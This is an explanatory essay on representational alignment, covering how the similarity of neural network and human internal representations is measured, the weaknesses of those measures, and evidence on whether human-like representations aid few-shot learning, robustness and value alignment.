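# Whether human-like internal representations make AI systems safer, more robust and easier to interpret

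## Internal representations and how their likeness to human ones is measured

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current image classifiers and chatbots, processes an input in layers. A photograph enters as pixel values, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives an answer such as "lizard". The numbers in between are the network's internal representation of the photograph. Researchers usually write a representation as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and often call it an embedding because it places the input in a space where inputs that the network treats as similar are close together.

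People form representations too. Nobody can observe these directly, so psychologists infer them from behaviour, such as which objects people call alike, and neuroscientists infer them from brain activity. John Locke asked whether two people represent colour in the same way, and researchers now ask similar questions about machines. The usual term is representational alignment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Here the two systems are a model and people, and a representation is "human-like" if it agrees closely with people's.

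### Three claims about likeness

Some researchers expect practical benefits from making models' representations more like human ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the broadest case in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, linking such representations to better generalisation, learning from fewer examples, robustness, interpretability and value alignment. Three of these matter most for safety, and each depends on a different mechanism.

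One claim is that human-like representations help a system learn human values. People can rate only a limited number of situations, so the system has to judge the rest by their similarity to the rated ones. A system that has learned that kicking a dog is wrong will probably extend the lesson to lizards if it represents them as close to dogs, but may not if it represents them as close to cacti.

A separate claim, about robustness, is that a system with human-like representations stays correct on unusual or hostile inputs, such as a blurred photograph or an image that an attacker has altered. People cope with many such inputs, so a system that relies on the same features should too.

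The remaining claim is that if a system divides the world into roughly the same categories as people do, a person can name what it encodes, predict what it will do and identify where it went wrong. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a matter of communication, in which agreement between two agents' representations affects how well they can understand and predict each other.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A system might group objects as people do and still be vulnerable to attacks, or it might withstand attacks by using features that no person could name. The claims also differ in strength. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, yet they find that models very unlike humans can also learn well from few examples. They also co-wrote the survey, which more cautiously describes similar representations as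 neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs. The two positions are compatible only if learning values takes more than producing the right outputs on the cases at hand, so the argument about values depends on what happens in new cases.

### Alignment of representations, of answers and of values

In AI safety, "alignment" on its own usually means value alignment, the degree to which a system acts in line with what people value. Representational alignment is the degree to which a system's internal representations resemble human ones. A model could in principle have human-like representations and still act against people's interests, just as a fraudster who shares most of a victim's concepts can use them to cheat the victim.

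A system can match human answers, which the survey calls behavioural alignment, without having human-like representations. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different procedures, and two image classifiers can both answer "lizard" although one represents the lizard as similar to a dog and the other as similar to a cactus. But if two systems give different answers, they must differ in their representations, in the step that turns a representation into an answer, or in both.

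Much current practice relies only on a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues note in their survey that observing outputs cannot establish whether a model will stay aligned with people or only appears aligned within the limits of a test. Safety researchers are interested in representations in large part because these may reveal how a model will treat inputs that no test has covered.

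### From people and networks to two comparable tables

A study of representational alignment needs a set of items, two systems that process them, a measurement taken from each, a way to turn each measurement into a representation, and a function that compares the two. Researchers choose all five, and each choice can affect the result.

The simplest way to measure human representations is to ask participants to rate how similar two items are, on a scale from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar". Researchers can ask a language model for the same ratings. In one study that Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe, GPT models rated the similarity of two colours, each given only as a numerical code. This method works even when researchers cannot access the model's internals, but it records only the model's answers, so researchers must infer the representation from them.

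Ratings are hard to compare across people, because one person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "very similar". The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by asking participants which of three pictures is least like the others. Someone who picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra has in effect said that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used a large collection of such choices called THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of everyday object. At that time it held 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, and it has since grown to 4.7 million responses. But 1,854 objects allow about 1.06 billion triplets, so the human data cover less than half of one per cent of them, and statistical models have to estimate the rest.

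In a third kind of task, participants drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they seem. Other studies use brain recordings instead of behaviour. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, compared the brain's responses to 118 images with those of a network. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs, to build a table of pairwise dissimilarities for each brain region, and magnetoencephalography, which tracks activity over time, to build one for each millisecond.

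The model's side is easier to obtain. The researcher runs the same images through the network and records the vector at a chosen layer. A common measure of the similarity of two items $i$ and $j$ is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends on which layer of the model the vectors come from, so a claim about "the model's representation" applies only to the layer measured. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the final layers agreed best with human odd-one-out choices, and that the training objective affected which of the last two agreed better.

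Ratings, brain scans and network vectors have no coordinates in common, so researchers cannot compare them directly. Instead, they use each one to make a table of the similarity between every pair of items, then compare the tables. For the same $n$ items, every table covers the same $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

### Two scores, worked through on four items

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates the two tables. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brains with each other and with computer models. A frequent choice is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the entries. The researcher ranks all pairs from least to most similar, once by the human table and once by the model's, and takes the difference $d_k$ between the two ranks of each pair $k$. With $m$ pairs and no ties, the score is

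$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose the items are a lizard, a dog, a cactus and a fern, and that people and a model give the six pairs these similarities:

| Pair | People | Model | Rank, people | Rank, model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–dog | .70 | .30 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| lizard–cactus | .10 | .60 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
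| lizard–fern | .15 | .50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog–cactus | .05 | .10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog–fern | .12 | .20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| cactus–fern | .80 | .70 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 14)/(6 \times 35) = 0.6$.

Triplet agreement breaks the same tables into small questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?". If $h$ stands for the human similarities and $s$ for the model's, the score is the share of questions that both tables answer alike:

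$$T = \frac{\#\{(a;\, b, c) : h_{ab} - h_{ac} \text{ and } s_{ab} - s_{ac} \text{ have the same sign}\}}{n(n-1)(n-2)/2}$$

Four items give 12 questions, three about each item. The model agrees with people on all nine questions about the dog, the cactus and the fern, and disagrees on all three about the lizard, so triplet agreement is 75%. People place the lizard closer to the dog than to the cactus, closer to the dog than to the fern, and slightly closer to the fern than to the cactus. The model reverses all three. This breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that the model has one specific fault, which is treating a lizard as something like a plant. A network that gave too much weight to green colour or to desert backgrounds could produce a table like this.

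Other measures give different scores for the same tables. In the odd-one-out task, four items make four triplets, and the model picks the same odd item as people in two of them. Pearson's correlation, which uses the similarities themselves instead of their ranks, is about 0.42. All these scores are correct, but they have different baselines. Random guessing gets half of the A-B-C questions right and a third of the odd-one-out triplets, so 75% on the first and 50% on the second are closer than they look.

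The choice of items matters even more. A researcher who happened to leave out the lizard would report complete alignment, because people and the model rank the three remaining pairs identically, making both Spearman's correlation and triplet agreement perfect.

### The noise ceiling

Even an ideal model falls short of a perfect score, because participants disagree with each other. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that disagreement. Researchers commonly estimate it by correlating each participant's table with the average of all the other participants' tables, then taking the mean of those correlations. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* used this procedure, with Spearman's correlation, on brain scans of people listening to sounds. The procedure gives a cautious estimate. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*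 adds an upper bound, which is the score of the single table that best fits all participants, since no model can beat that table.

To make the model's score comparable with the participants' scores, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* correlates the model's table with each participant's table separately and averages the results. Whether 0.6 is a good score for the lizard model depends on how closely the participants' tables agree. If one person's table typically correlates at 0.65 with the average of the rest, the model has little room to improve, but if that figure is 0.95, it has a lot.

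The ceiling on odd-one-out accuracy for THINGS is about 67%. Its creators showed each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to many participants and found that nobody could predict an individual's choice more reliably than that. Some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. Guessing gives 33%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

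Carelessness does not explain all of this disagreement. The survey cites a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and kinship aligned well but words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less. A "human" similarity table is in practice an average over the people who took part, so a model can agree with it while differing from any given person or group.

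### What a high score leaves open

A model that comes close to the ceiling may still rely on different features from people. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built counterexamples to the idea that similar representations imply shared features. They trained one copy of a standard image classifier on ordinary small photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network's similarity table also had pixels far apart on the image.

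The second network learned to use only the pixel, and its accuracy fell to near chance on photographs without it. Yet the RSA score between the two networks on photographs with the pixel was nearly as high as that between two ordinary networks. Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' table as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

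This is a serious warning for the claim about robustness, because the system had an excellent alignment score and no robustness. The experimenters contrived the positions of the giveaway pixels, but they reply that natural images can cause the same problem because real categories are nested. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and both differ from aeroplanes in all three, so a network that used only texture and a person who relied mainly on shape could end up with similar tables. This reply has force because most studies rely on ordinary photographs of such categories. The score collapsed as soon as the test images lacked the pixel, just as the lizard model's faults appear only if someone tests a lizard. As a partial remedy, the survey therefore recommends varied items, including some designed to separate features that normally go together, although this helps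 only with confounds that somebody has thought of.

Another problem is that different measures of likeness to humans, or to primates more generally, often rank models differently. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, took 80 vision models with complete results on 69 measures, including similarity to brain recordings and the tendency to make the same mistakes as people. The average correlation between two measures was only 0.198, and some pairs correlated negatively. In a smaller set of models, agreement with human odd-one-out choices correlated more strongly with similarity to an early stage of visual processing in the brain than with other measures of behaviour. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the measures are sound, alignment with human perception is best thought of as having several dimensions. Researchers who report that "human-like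 models are more robust" therefore need to name the measure they used, because another might pick out different models.

Part of the disagreement comes from the mathematics of the measures. In an example from the survey, one system devotes 99% of its units to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. A regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's would rate them as identical, since both systems contain both signals, but RSA would rate them as very different.

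Many studies also adjust a model before scoring it. They use human choices to learn a linear transformation that stretches some directions in the model's space and shrinks others, then test the adjusted model on new images. This raises scores considerably. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the top-scoring model is really the one most like the source of the data. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices, then used each in turn to generate artificial choices as inconsistent as people's. When they refitted all 20 models to these artificial choices, the model that had produced them came first less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million triplets to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000. Leaving the models unadjusted does not solve the problem, because they then predict human choices much less well. Small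 differences in rank between adjusted models are therefore weak evidence about which one represents the world more as people do.

Even a sound measure applied to well-chosen items can miss some of what a system computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of an input. The easy property could be read from a weighted sum of the input values, while the hard one depended on those values in a more complicated way. A network trained this way reported both properties without error on new inputs, but in its last internal layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses what these results mean for comparisons between systems.

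RSA builds its table from distances, and the properties that vary most dominate those distances, so a network that computed both the easy and the hard property looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard properties even resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to networks' tendency to learn easy features first, and partly to the several forms a hard feature can take, which do not translate into each other.

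The same result casts doubt on the noise ceiling. If two people compute the same hard property but encode it in incompatible ways, their tables will differ on it, and the standard calculation will count the difference as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling and still lack the property. This may matter most for the claim about values. Whether a person in a scene has given consent is probably a hard property in this sense, unlike whether the scene contains an animal or a plant, so a high overall score would be weak evidence about how a model represents consent.

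*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. As two representations approached perfect similarity on the paper's measure, they became almost certain to support nearly equal accuracy, though equally accurate systems often had dissimilar representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) reaches a stricter conclusion for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. In these networks, RSA reliably reflects shared function only when constraints on the solution leave a single possible similarity table. Near-perfect agreement can therefore be informative, but comparisons between models and people rarely reach it, and the survey reports that most vision models align poorly with people before any adjustment.

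### Correlational and interventional evidence

Many studies take existing models, measure how human-like each one is, measure something desirable such as accuracy on distorted images, and check whether the two are correlated. Sucholutsky and Griffiths did this with 491 vision models. Such evidence is easy to gather and covers many models, but existing models differ in many ways at once, so something other than human-likeness may explain the correlation.

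In the odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a model's architecture and size had almost no effect on its agreement with people, but its training data and training objective had a large effect. Models trained on larger and more varied datasets, or on images paired with text, agreed with people better. Varied data could also make a model more robust for reasons unrelated to human likeness, in which case robustness and human likeness would rise together across models even if neither influenced the other.

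In an intervention, researchers change the representation of one model and compare the result with a control. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, though it examined the internal organisation of networks, not their likeness to people. The researchers trained 20 networks to read handwritten digits in the normal way, and 20 more with an extra term in the objective that pushed individual units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups, and RSA scores barely differed, at 0.958 and 0.961. On heavily blurred digits, however, the normal networks scored 31.8% and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small and the task is a toy one, but the extra term was the only planned difference between the groups. The experiment therefore supports the causal claim that changing the networks' internal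 organisation altered their robustness while barely changing the alignment score, which a survey of existing models could not do.

To test whether human likeness itself helps, a researcher has to raise a model's agreement with people while holding everything else fixed. The AligNet method tries to raise agreement by training vision models on human similarity judgements. Holding everything else fixed is harder, because training on these judgements also gives the model more data and more training time, and either could improve it. A good control therefore receives the same amount of extra training on judgements that carry no human information, such as shuffled ones. If only the model trained on the real judgements improves, the improvement comes from the structure in those judgements.

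Interventions on particular features also have limits. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found using the same tools, which favour easy features. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others, so that only one mechanism seems to be at work.

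## Why shared similarity structure should help a model learn from few examples

The most developed argument that human-like representations benefit a model concerns few-shot learning, in which a system learns a new category or task from a handful of labelled examples. Few-shot learning is relevant to safety because human ratings are scarce. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) treat each label as a message from a person to a model and work out how much of it is lost when the two represent the world differently. They then test the resulting prediction on 491 vision models.

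They begin by imagining a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a twenty-first-century chemist. Both have handled the same metals and acids for years. If the chemist demonstrates a reaction, the alchemist will probably generalise it badly, for instance by expecting it to work with every substance of the same colour, because the substances the alchemist sees as similar do not match those that react similarly.

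The alchemist disagrees with the teacher and is also wrong about chemistry, but the theorem covers only the disagreement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat accuracy as a separate condition. Human-like representations help a model learn about the world to the extent that people represent it accurately, which they do not do in every domain.

### Labels as answers about similarity

The argument uses a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Both know the same $n$ objects, and each has a representation of them. Alice then sees a new object that Bob cannot see, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among the others. Alice can only answer triplet questions, such as "is the new object closer to the dog than to the cactus?", and she answers from her own representation.

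Each answer lets Bob rule out part of his space. He draws a boundary equally far from the dog and the cactus, and if Alice says "closer to the dog", he discards everything on the cactus side. With $n$ known objects there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, each with its own boundary. In a space of $d$ dimensions, these boundaries divide the space into on the order of $n^{2d}$ regions, and Bob has to find the right one. An answer can at best halve the number of remaining regions, so he needs at least about $\log_2 n^{2d} = 2d \log_2 n$ answers. Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak proved a bound of this kind in 2011, usually written $\Omega(d \log n)$, where $\Omega$ means "grows at least in proportion to".

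Real teachers give labels rather than triplets, but a label also carries information about relative similarity. Labelling a photograph "dog" tells the learner that it is more similar to the known dogs than to the known cats or cacti. Learning a new category then means locating its centre or boundary, and a student who needs fewer triplets also needs fewer labels.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose Bob's representation disagrees with Alice's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of triplets, so their triplet agreement is $1-\varepsilon$. On those triplets, Alice's answer makes Bob choose the wrong side of the boundary. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a binary symmetric channel, the standard model in information theory of a line that flips each bit with a fixed probability.

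A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Bob, however, does not know whether any particular answer has been flipped, and his uncertainty about that is the entropy

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

The channel's capacity is one bit minus this uncertainty, $C = 1 - H(\varepsilon)$. If Bob disagrees on one triplet in ten, then $H(0.1) = 0.1 \times 3.32 + 0.9 \times 0.152 \approx 0.469$, so each answer provides about 0.531 bits of usable information. Bob still needs the same total amount of information, so the minimum number of answers rises by a factor of $1/C$, about 1.9 here, to $\Omega(d \log n / C)$.

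| Share of triplets in dispute, $\varepsilon$ | Usable bits per answer, $C$ | Cost relative to full agreement, $1/C$ | Answers needed where full agreement needs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 5.3 | 106 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 34 | 688 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unlimited | no number suffices |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.9 | 38 |

The number of answers Bob needs rises slowly at first, then very steeply as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Alice's answers have no relation to Bob's representation and he learns nothing from them. Above 0.5, the number falls again. If Bob knows that nine answers in ten are flipped, he can reverse every answer and be wrong only one time in ten, just as he would be at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

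According to the theorem, when two students share a teacher, the one whose $\varepsilon$ lies further from 0.5, in either direction, needs fewer answers. Few-shot performance plotted against alignment should therefore form a U, with good results at both extremes and poor results between them. This prediction is a better test than "more alignment is better" would be, because few people would have guessed that a model could gain by being less like humans.

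Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the framework to robustness in an appendix. They derive the same U-shaped curve for domain shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives, provided that the change does not affect the teacher. For adversarial examples, which they define as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, they predict that robustness improves steadily with alignment. They add that the U shape may partly return when researchers measure robustness by counting wrong labels, as nearly all do. Either shape would therefore be consistent with the theory, so a test of adversarial robustness provides little evidence for or against it.

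### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied 491 image classifiers from a public library, all trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. For comparison, they used over 425,000 similarity judgements that 1,200 people had made on six sets of images. They computed the Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and triplet agreement between each model's similarities and the human ones, then averaged each measure over the six sets.

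To measure few-shot learning, they used CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They left each model's internal representation unchanged and trained simple classifiers on it with 1 to 80 examples per category. One was a logistic regression on the model's second-to-last layer, and two others were small neural networks.

Accuracy tended to be higher at both ends of the alignment scale. Sucholutsky and Griffiths gave each model a score of $z^2 = ((x-\mu)/\sigma)^2$, where $x$ is its alignment and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the models. The score is large for models far from the average in either direction, so a positive correlation with accuracy indicates a U-shaped relationship. On CIFAR100 the correlation was positive and significant, and they estimate that alignment can predict about 20% of the variance in one-shot performance, a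 sizeable share for a single property given how many other design choices affect a network.

They repeated the few-shot test on pictures less like those used to measure alignment. The effect was weaker for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and weaker still for MNIST (handwritten digits), though it was still statistically significant on both. A model's agreement with people about animals and household objects is apparently a poor guide to how well it will learn digits. It would presumably be at least as poor a guide to something as far from photographs as moral judgement.

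They tested robustness on three further collections. ImageNet-A contains natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise but many models misclassify. ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet categories, such as paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average percentage of images classified correctly by the five most aligned models, the five nearest the average and the five least aligned.

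| Test images | Measure of alignment | Five most aligned | Five nearest average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial | Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Natural adversarial | Triplet | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| Renditions | Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Renditions | Triplet | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| Sketches | Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Sketches | Triplet | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

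The most aligned models came first and the middling ones last in every row. The most striking figures come from Pearson's correlation, but the theorem is about triplets, and by triplet agreement the top and bottom groups are only about three points apart on sketches. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that Pearson's correlation does better because people's ratings show how similar two things are, which is information that triplets leave out. They acknowledge that their theory would need to be extended to cover Pearson's correlation.

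Five models per group is also very few. Across all 491 models, accuracy on these three collections correlated with the squared score at between 0.15 and 0.24. These correlations are statistically significant but account for only about 2 to 6% of the variation between models. For the natural adversarial images, plain alignment predicted accuracy better than the squared score did, which fits a steady rise in accuracy with alignment better than a U-shaped curve.

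A model's general quality explains part of the pattern in the table. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on the natural adversarial images, 0.82 with renditions and 0.86 with sketches, and it also has a weak U-shaped relation to alignment. The five middling models may therefore have been worse classifiers in general. Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for ImageNet accuracy in their correlations, but the group averages are not adjusted for it.

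The natural adversarial images are photographs chosen because they confuse typical ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50, a standard network, typically gets none of them right, according to *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes that accompany the model library. Models of average alignment are probably typical in other ways too, so some of the dip in the middle may come from how the images were chosen. Sucholutsky and Griffiths reason the same way about a relabelled version of ImageNet, on which models of middling alignment gained the most. Older models, also of middling alignment, had determined which of its images needed new labels. This explanation is harder to apply to the sketches, where the middle group also came last.

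### Whether the theorem explains the curve

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a curve of roughly the predicted U shape in their experiments, and they say the experiments confirm the theory. But there are several gaps between the theorem and the models, and these matter most on the left-hand side of the U.

The proof concludes that one student needs fewer answers than another because the lower bound on the number it needs is smaller. That does not follow, since a student may need far more answers than its lower bound. Claude Shannon's coding theorem partly repairs the argument, because it guarantees that a sender can get arbitrarily close to the channel's capacity. But this guarantee applies to long messages in a code designed to correct errors, whereas a few-shot learner gets a short message that nobody has encoded in that way. The formula $1/C$ is therefore best read as a rough guide to how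 disagreement increases the number of answers a student needs.

A binary symmetric channel also flips each bit independently, whereas real disagreements cluster. The earlier model that treated a lizard as something like a plant disagreed with people on a quarter of the triplets, all of them about the lizard, so the formula implies that a student needs 5.3 times the minimum number of answers. But if the new object is a dog, every answer from the teacher is reliable and the student needs no extra answers. If it is a lizard, every answer is misleading, and more answers of the same kind only repeat the mistake. Average agreement is therefore a poor guide to which categories a model will learn badly, and someone who plans to teach it about a particular category needs to know the agreement for that category.

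Good performance on the left-hand side of the U requires more than clustering. According to the theorem, a poorly aligned student does well only if it disagrees with the teacher on more than half of all triplets and corrects for this by reversing the answers. A student that reversed human similarities without correcting for it would do terribly. Shown one photograph of a dog, it would extend the label to the images people find least like a dog, because it placed those nearest. The simple classifiers in the experiment had no explicit step for detecting and undoing such a reversal.

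There is also little reason to think that any of the 491 models were reversed in this sense. People supplied the ImageNet labels, so a network that learned from them should place two dogs closer together than a dog and a teapot. The squared score cannot distinguish reversed models from those that are only less aligned than average, because it measures distance from the average of the models tested, while the theorem's minimum is at chance. Chance is 0.5 for triplet agreement but 0 for a correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to agreement on about two thirds of triplets if the similarities are roughly normally distributed. If nearly all the models agreed with people more often than chance, the theorem would predict that performance rises steadily with alignment across the whole range, and the good performance of the least aligned models would count against it.

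There may be a more ordinary explanation for those models. To learn a category from a few photographs, a classifier mainly needs the category's members to lie close together and apart from everything else. It hardly matters whether the lizards as a group lie nearer to the dogs or to the cacti. A model could therefore disagree with people about how categories relate and still learn each one quickly. The theorem gives every triplet equal weight, so it does not separate this local structure from the relations between categories. Later work suggests that the difference matters. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that a naive attempt to make representations more human-like disturbed their local structure and harmed performance, whereas a method that preserved local structure improved few-shot learning.

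The low end of the curve might even depend on one kind of model. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that models cluster by architecture. Almost all MobileNets, which are small networks designed for phones, have low-to-medium alignment and learn poorly from few examples. Almost all NFNets, another type of network, have high alignment and learn moderately or very well. BEiT, a family of networks that first learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture, is an obvious candidate for the low end. The appendix lists four BEiT models, which could fill four of the five places in the least aligned group. It doesn't give their scores, but the paper's supplementary data includes the full results, so rerunning the analysis without BEiT would be an easy check.

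Clustering also makes the correlations look more certain than they are. Of the 491 models, 24 are versions of a single design, EfficientNet, that differ only in size and training recipe. These models are not independent observations, so a significance test that treats them as independent will give $p$-values that are too small.

Here too, training may separately improve both alignment and few-shot learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with over 21,000 categories, tended to have higher alignment and better few-shot learning. Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, also seemed to raise both. If the argument from communication is right, alignment should still help when the data and training are held constant.

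### "Often sufficient, but not necessary"

From these results Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with humans is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for a model to use limited data well, be robust and generalise. The most aligned models did best in every experiment, but the least aligned models still did better than moderately aligned ones. The two researchers think this pattern explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether alignment helps, because a study that compared moderately aligned models with poorly aligned ones could find that alignment hurts.

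The claim that alignment is unnecessary for learning from few examples is well supported, because some models in the experiment were unlike people and still learned well. This is true whatever the reason for their success, and it does not depend on the U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance.

The claim that alignment is often sufficient is weaker. In the same study, making a standard ResNet deeper raised its alignment without improving its few-shot learning. The networks that Dujmović and colleagues trained to rely on a giveaway pixel or patch are a counterexample for robustness. "Sufficient" also suggests that alignment causes these benefits, which a comparison of existing models cannot establish.

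Based on the U, Sucholutsky and Griffiths also suggest that a developer who cannot reach high alignment, for example because human judgements are expensive to collect, might do better to avoid alignment altogether, since a small increase could move a model from the low-alignment end into the middle. This advice holds only if low alignment itself causes the good performance at that end. If that performance instead reflects a few unusual but capable networks, making another model less human-like would not help.

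### Later evidence from teaching and from language models

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up experiment that changed alignment directly. The researchers arranged items on a grid, where each item's position stood for its representation. The teacher, a computer program, chose one labelled example per category, and the student had to label the rest. The researchers made the teacher's representation less like the student's by randomly swapping items on the teacher's grid, and they controlled how many of the teacher's labels were wrong.

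Simulated students gave each item the label of the nearest example. For a given rate of teacher error, they always did better with higher alignment, as long as that rate was not too high. The researchers then had the program teach 480 people, using either plain grid positions or stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied across the grid. Higher alignment generally helped these students too. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with 40% errors and an alignment of 0.8, although the researchers varied the error rate for human students only afterwards, in the analysis. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, apparently because people did not expect categories of that shape and often ignored the nearest example.

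This is better evidence for the communication argument than the comparison of 491 models, because the teachers differed only in the ways the researchers chose. However, it tests only half of the U-shaped curve. Random swaps can reduce agreement to chance but cannot systematically reverse a representation, so the experiment never included the kind of student whose performance should recover according to the theorem. The task is also very simple, and the random swaps are much more like the independent noise assumed in the proof than the clustered errors of a real network.

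Work on language models has so far related human-like similarity structure to general ability, which includes much besides learning from few examples. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared the similarity structure of 77 openly available models with people's, using 35,000 answers from each model about which of two everyday objects was more like a third. More human-like models tended to score higher on standard benchmarks of general ability, with correlations from 0.36 on a test of multi-step reasoning to 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult tasks. These correlations measure straight-line relationships, so they could not have revealed a U-shaped one.

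The exceptions show that a language model can be highly capable without having the closest match to human similarity judgements, and that a close match does not guarantee ability. Studdiford and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, was less aligned with people than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, an older and far smaller system that only assigns each word a fixed vector, was notably well aligned although it cannot carry out instructions at all. Their paper cites the 2023 study as evidence that more aligned models learn better from few examples. That fairly describes the most aligned vision models, but it leaves out the poorly aligned ones that also did better than average.

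## Training human similarity judgements into vision models

Correlations across existing models cannot show whether human likeness itself helps, so some researchers have changed models' representations directly. They start with how categories are arranged, which ordinary training leaves open. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs must keep a thousand categories apart, but its objective doesn't reward one arrangement over another, so tabby cats can end up nearer to raccoons than to other cats without penalty.

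Contrastive training has a similar gap. It pulls matching items together, such as a photograph and its caption, and pushes other items apart. Once a group of items is far from everything else, its exact location hardly affects the objective. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes local structure (which images are close neighbours) from global structure (how broad groups such as animals, food and tools lie relative to each other). Ordinary training controls the local structure but does little to constrain the global structure.

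### Whether larger models become more human-like on their own

Better vision models do not seem to organise the world much more as people do, so they may need to be trained to do it. In the 2023 odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099 across all the models tested. Among models trained on images paired with text, it was negative.

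The better classifiers had learned something about how categories group together. On a similar triplet task, with answers taken from the CIFAR-100 dataset's official groupings, success correlated closely with ImageNet accuracy. But those groupings evidently differ from the ones people use when they compare everyday objects. The models represented food and animals well but did badly on triplets that depended on whether an object was related to sport or royalty.

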